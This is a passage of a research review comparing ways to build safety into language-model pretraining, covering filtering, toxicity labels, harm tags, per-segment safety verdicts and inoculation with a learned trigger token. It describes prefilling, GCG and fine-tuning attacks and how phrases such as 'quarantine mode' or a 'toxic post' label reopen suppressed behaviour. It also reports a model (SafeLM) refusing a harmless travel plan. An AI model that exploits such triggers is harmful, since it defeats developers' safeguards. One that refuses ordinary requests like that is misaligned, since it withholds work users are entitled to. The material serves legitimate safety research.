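The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes from work of this kind that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad fields of knowledge rather than to narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge from tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specific knowledge.

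O'Brien and colleagues supported their side of the distinction by attacking models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. The agreement between *Deep Ignorance* and the international report is not entirely independent, however, because Stephen Casper co-wrote both.

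The distinction between knowledge and behaviour may also be too simple. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that filtering has produced durable safeguards when it covered entire fields of science or engineering, but not when it covered niche scientific topics. On O'Brien and colleagues' account, filtering should work well against niche topics, because they are precise knowledge.

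Marosi and Antal's results suggest another way to separate cases, by how much of an ability a model can rebuild from the text that remains. If only a narrow topic in virology is removed, the model can still draw on the rest of virology. If all of medicine is removed, it has much less to draw on. Writing an insult takes only ordinary words and some knowledge of what hurts people, which a model can pick up from novels, news and family arguments.

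This would explain why a toxicity filter leaves models with so much ability to write abuse, but not why it makes them worse at recognizing it. Recognition may depend more on seeing how people use and respond to abusive language, and a filter that removes whole pages also removes those exchanges.

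## Writing labels and safety comments into the training text

If a model learns to recognize abuse partly from how people respond to it, a developer can add a response to training text that lacks one. A label such as "This is a toxic post" gives the model a judgment it would otherwise have to infer from replies. But most labelling methods keep the harmful words as training targets, so the model also learns to write them.

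### Labels in front of the text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues labeled training text with control tokens, special tokens that signal what kind of text follows. They chose each token by scoring the text against human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of about 100 million parameters trained this way had lower toxicity scores than fine-tuned ones. Also in 2023, Google added control tokens for toxicity to a small part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model.

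*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used ordinary words as labels instead. It introduced MEDA and INST, the two labelling methods that Li and colleagues compared with activation steering. MEDA puts a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" before each post, while INST puts a sentence, either "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". To get harmless text, the user starts the prompt with "toxicity: 0" or "This is a non-toxic post:". MEDA cut the probability of toxic output by 54% and INST by 61%. Neither method reduced performance much on five standard language tasks or on four bias-detection tests, which measure a form of recognition.

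The standing objection is that the model still learns to write toxic text, and anyone who types "This is a toxic post:" can ask for it. The position of the label also affects what the model practises. The loss on a labelled post splits in one of two ways:

label first: −log p(label) − log p(text | label)

label last: −log p(text) − log p(label | text)

Putting the label before the text trains the model to write text that fits a given label, while putting it after trains the model to judge text it has just read. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose 5% of posts are toxic, and the model gives "People like you should be run out of this town" ten times as high a probability after the toxic label as after the non-toxic one. The sentence then has a (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34% chance of being toxic. A model trained with labels first may therefore hold the information a moderator needs,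 but someone has to compare the two probabilities to extract it.

### Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues combined a label with several kinds of rewritten text. They prepared the data for their 1.7-billion-parameter models in five steps:

1. Score every page for harm, from 0 to 5. Two classifiers did this, a prompted Qwen 2.5 model and a smaller model fine-tuned on about 10,000 pages that a GPT-4 model had labelled. The higher score counted.
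2. Rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3. Llama 3.1 8B turned them into lessons, podcasts and conversations that explain the harm. A page about a postcard of a lynching became a talk between a parent and a child.
3. Turn the pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
4. Turn those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.
5. Insert a special warning token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in harmful text.

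Taking the higher of two scores catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. Some of the other classifiers tested were far too strict. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

The tag has about a 5% chance of appearing at each position in harmful text and never appears in safe text. To predict it well, the model has to estimate how likely the passage is to be harmful. Before the first tag appears, the best prediction is roughly

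p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(harmful | text so far)

SafeBeam, a search method, uses this estimate while the model writes. It keeps several possible continuations, discards the half with the highest tag probability at each step, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

The roughly 100 tags in a harmful passage of 2,000 tokens probably don't give the model 100 separate chances to practice recognizing harmful text. Safe text has no tags, so once the first one has appeared, the model can predict the others without using the meaning of the passage.

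Maini and colleagues then instruction-tuned the models with safety examples. Next, they fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths problems, which often weakens a model's refusals, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
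| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tag added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The changes to the text account for 18.8 points of the 30.4-point fall, and the tag with SafeBeam accounts for the other 11.6. Maini and colleagues argue that the tag must be used from pretraining onward, because a model trained with it only during instruction tuning still complied with about 30% of requests. But that model also seems to have been trained without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which may explain much of the gap.

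Filtering alone made the model slightly more compliant with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This would fit the evidence that filtering weakens recognition, but their tests measured compliance, not recognition. A model may refuse a request because it recognizes the harm, or because the request resembles the thousands that are refused in its training data.

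### Starting early or late

The same research group did test recognition in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. For three models, they added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout, so it was in effect a filtered model.

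The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models, and the filtered model was the least safe before instruction tuning. With SafeBeam, starting immediately usually worked best, except against GCG attacks, where starting at 20% or 60% worked better.

To measure recognition, Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes that separated safe from unsafe web text. Starting earlier improved the separation slightly without tags and more clearly with them, and the model that had tags from the beginning did best. The trend was similar in the first, middle and last layers. The last layer separated the texts best, whereas Waldis and colleagues found that information about toxicity was strongest in the lower layers of other models. Sam and colleagues show the scores only in charts.

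This result supports labelling, but the test favours the tagged models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the probe's data, and the classifiers that placed the tags learned from the same kind of judgments on the same kind of web text. A tagged model could score well by learning to reproduce those judgments, including their mistakes. Probes on CivilComments would be a fairer test.

The models that started reading the added data earlier also read more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter as well, since safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This argument works well for the attack results. It does not work for the probes, where an earlier start did improve separation, because more tags could explain that improvement just as well as earlier tags.

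### A safety verdict every hundred words

In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that added 4chan posts, moved the label to the end of the text it describes. Their method in *Beyond Safe Data*, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. The smallest Qwen3Guard model classifies each segment, and the pipeline inserts a label after it, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". An end-of-text token follows every unsafe label, so the model being trained also learns to stop there.

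Writing s_k for a segment and r_k for its verdict, the training loss is

L = −Σ_k [ log p(s_k | s_1, r_1, …, s_{k−1}, r_{k−1}) + log p(r_k | s_1, r_1, …, s_k) ]

The first term of the loss trains the model to predict the next token in all the text, including harmful segments. The second trains it to classify text, with hundreds of millions of classifications across the whole corpus. This teaches the model to recognize harm much more directly than hoping that a reply to an insult will show what was wrong with it.

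Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with these verdicts. During instruction tuning, they started each answer with a verdict on the user's request and put more verdicts throughout. A comparison model had verdicts only in instruction tuning. Both models classified answers to requests from four public safety datasets. Most of the datasets contain only requests, so the researchers had the base version of Qwen2-72B write the answers.

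| Verdicts present in | Unsafe answers caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 80.35% | 97.75% | 88.20% |
| Pretraining and instruction tuning | 91.22% | 94.89% | 93.02% |

For every 1,000 unsafe answers in the test, the second model would catch about 912 instead of 804, but raise about 49 false alarms instead of 18. Most moderators would accept that trade-off. The test is also closer to real moderation than a probe is, because the models produced these verdicts themselves.

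Both models were pretrained on the same educational web text, which its creators had already filtered, so the improvement came from the labels and not from more harmful text. This slightly complicates the argument against filtering, since a developer can improve recognition without adding abusive text to the corpus. But Li, Tang and colleagues did not test whether labels would help more on text with more abuse.

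The model seems to have learned about as much as it could from its teacher, Qwen3Guard, which caught 91.3% of the unsafe answers from these datasets, almost exactly the same share as the new model. A developer who needs only a moderator could instead run Qwen3Guard, which is about a third of the size.

A student that matches its teacher this closely will probably copy the teacher's mistakes too. Qwen3Guard correctly passed 96.4% of safe answers but only 62.6% of safe requests. In a sample from the training data, it marked one segment of an old speech mocking trust in treaties with Native Americans "Controversial: Unethical Acts" and the next segment violent. In Stranisci and colleagues' comparison, it also flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. Writing verdicts into the pretraining text would repeat such errors across the whole corpus.

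Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Verdicts in pretraining improved classification at every size, but their advantage over verdicts only in instruction tuning shrank quickly as model size increased. They suggest that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining. Alternatively, very large models may hardly need verdicts in pretraining at all.

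### Stopping after the harm has begun

The verdicts also helped the models resist attacks. A prefilling attack supplies the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The table gives the percentage of attacks that led to an answer GPT-5.4-mini judged unsafe. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests, and SafeLM is the model that Maini and colleagues released.

| Model | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
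|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | 64.24 | 21.19 | 35.70 |
| Verdicts in pretraining only | 65.45 | 22.37 | 60.15 |
| Verdicts in instruction tuning only | 17.68 | 4.89 | 7.41 |
| Verdicts in both | 7.47 | 2.89 | 1.56 |
| SafeLM | 60.91 | 24.89 | 23.55 |

Most of the protection comes from adding verdicts during instruction tuning, which accounts for 46.6 points of the 56.8-point gap between the first model and the best one on prefilling attacks. Adding verdicts only during pretraining helped before instruction tuning. On a test of completing harmful text, the pretrained model failed 2.92% of the time with verdicts and 9.89% without them. After ordinary instruction tuning, the pretraining verdicts gave no protection.

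SafeLM did poorly here, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the tests left out SafeBeam, which SafeLM's tag works best with. SafeLM also refused too much. For example, it declined to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, partly because the style was "not a culturally appropriate" way to plan a trip.

The model judges text only after writing it, so it can still produce harmful text before a verdict stops it. In one example, an attacker prefilled the start of an answer about breaking into a car. The model continued for about a sentence, labelled the result "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts" and stopped. An insult like "People like you should be run out of this town" is only ten words long, so it would be complete before the first verdict. To keep users from seeing such text, a developer would have to hold back each segment until its verdict arrives.

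Shorter segments would shorten the delay. In smaller models, prefilling attacks succeeded 21% of the time with segments of up to 100 words, 27% at 200 and 39% at 300, but the rate fell to 33% at 1,000. Li, Tang and colleagues did not test a limit below 100 words.

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from giving verdicts. To counter this, a provider that controls the fine-tuning can mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and make every answer begin with the marker that opens a verdict. With both measures, the rate of unsafe compliance was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them. The method offers little protection for a model with public parameters, because anyone who downloads it can leave both measures out.

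### Filtering and rewriting in an invented medical world

Li, Tang and colleagues argue that even perfectly safe data can produce an unsafe model. To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of 10,000 drugs and 1,500 effects, some harmless and some dangerous. A model is allowed to say that drug B causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, and to name a drug that lowers blood pressure. It must not answer someone who asks which drug will cause heart failure.

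The researchers pretrained 135-million-parameter models from scratch on roughly 2.5 billion tokens about this world. They taught the models to refuse the forbidden questions, then attacked them with prefilling and with fine-tuning on harmless data.

Filtering removed every statement that went from a dangerous effect to its cause. The model still gave the forbidden answer in 30.6% of prefilling attacks and in 43.2% of cases after fine-tuning. Its training text still included the fact that drug B causes heart failure, and it had learned from the harmless examples how to go from an effect to a drug. Marosi and Antal's chess models similarly learned most of a missing skill from the remaining games.

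Rewriting did worse, with attack rates of 43% and 62%, probably because the rewritten statements still named the drug and only added that the effect was dangerous. A stricter filter that removed every mention of a dangerous effect brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

With safety verdicts added to the filtered data, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on permitted questions was 75%. A model that had verdicts only in instruction tuning gave the forbidden answer in up to 44.2% of prefilling attacks, so verdicts at that stage do not explain these results. Most of the benefit in this world came from pretraining, unlike in the experiments on web text.

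MedSafetyWorld is good evidence that filtering can fail when the remaining text implies what the filter removed. It can't show how often this happens with real data, because Li, Tang and colleagues designed the world so that every forbidden answer was the reverse of an allowed fact. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filter covering a whole area of dangerous biology worked much better. Toxicity may be closer to MedSafetyWorld, since almost any text contains the material for an insult.

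The comparison also does not test context-only text. If the loss were masked on the forbidden statements, the model would still learn from the allowed ones that drug B causes heart failure, so masking would probably fail in the same way as filtering.

### Masking the label instead of the harmful text

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trains the model to predict harmful text but never the label, which is nearly the opposite of how SLUNG uses the loss mask.

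The method adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and gives it a meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The midtraining data includes about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents that show AI systems misbehaving in a special mode named by the new token. Comments in the documents explain that the systems behave well outside that mode. The researchers then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, always with the new token in the system prompt. They hoped the model would connect the bad advice with the token and behave well without it.

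This partly worked. When tested without the token, the model gave bad advice on similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. On broader tests, the two models misbehaved 17% and 41% of the time. But a plain-English instruction to give harmful advice, used during fine-tuning and removed afterwards, did better on the similar questions and about as well on the broader tests.

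Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, the model trained with a mask on the token behaved as well as an otherwise identical model trained without the mask. Afterward, the unmasked model was much less safe when the token was absent. The masked model also scored slightly higher on general ability, and it picked up harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, about as readily as the other model.

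The mask may have helped because a model trained to predict the token learns which words tend to come before it. A risky question might then set off the behaviour associated with the token even when the token is missing. If so, masking conflicts with Safety Reflection Pretraining, which teaches recognition by training the model to predict the label from the text. *Inoculation Midtraining* did not test recognition, so it can't show whether the mask weakened it.

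The experiment also provides some of the best evidence for the old objection to labels. Putting the token back in the system prompt raised misbehaviour to roughly the level of the model without midtraining. A developer can stop users from typing a special token, but ordinary words had a similar effect. The rate of bad advice rose from 21% to 38% when the prompt mentioned "sandbox mode", to 43% for "simulation mode" and to 51% for "quarantine mode", a phrase close to the token's name.

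### What each design trains the model to predict

| Design | Harmful words | Label | What the developer has to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDA and INST | Target and context | In front of the text; target and context | Every post, toxic or not |
| Safety Pretraining's tag | Target and context | Scattered through the text; target and context | Harmful passages |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | Target and context | After each segment; target and context | Every segment, safe or unsafe |
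| Inoculation Midtraining | Target and context | Context only | Synthetic documents and the risky fine-tuning data |
| Masked SLUNG | Context only | None | Harmful words or sentences |

SLUNG is the only design here that removes the harmful words from the training targets, and the only one that never labels them as harmful. It depends on informative text after the harmful passage. A written label can provide such text anywhere, even on a page that is entirely abusive. But the model can learn only the classifier's categories from a label, while a good reply might show who the insult was aimed at and why it hurt.

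Labels also make classification errors more harmful. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, a model trained with masking loses some practice in writing it, while a model trained with labels learns to call it unsafe. If the classifier misses an insult, both models learn to write it, and the one trained with labels also learns to call it safe.

A developer could combine the two methods by masking the loss on harmful segments while still training the model on the verdicts that follow them. For an unsafe segment, the loss would be −log p(verdict | text), so the model would practise judging the segment but not writing it. No one appears to have tried this. Li, Tang and colleagues' pipeline already marks the unsafe segments, so the change would be small. It would be useful to compare models trained with and without the mask, both on classification and on how much harmful text they write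 with the verdicts switched off.
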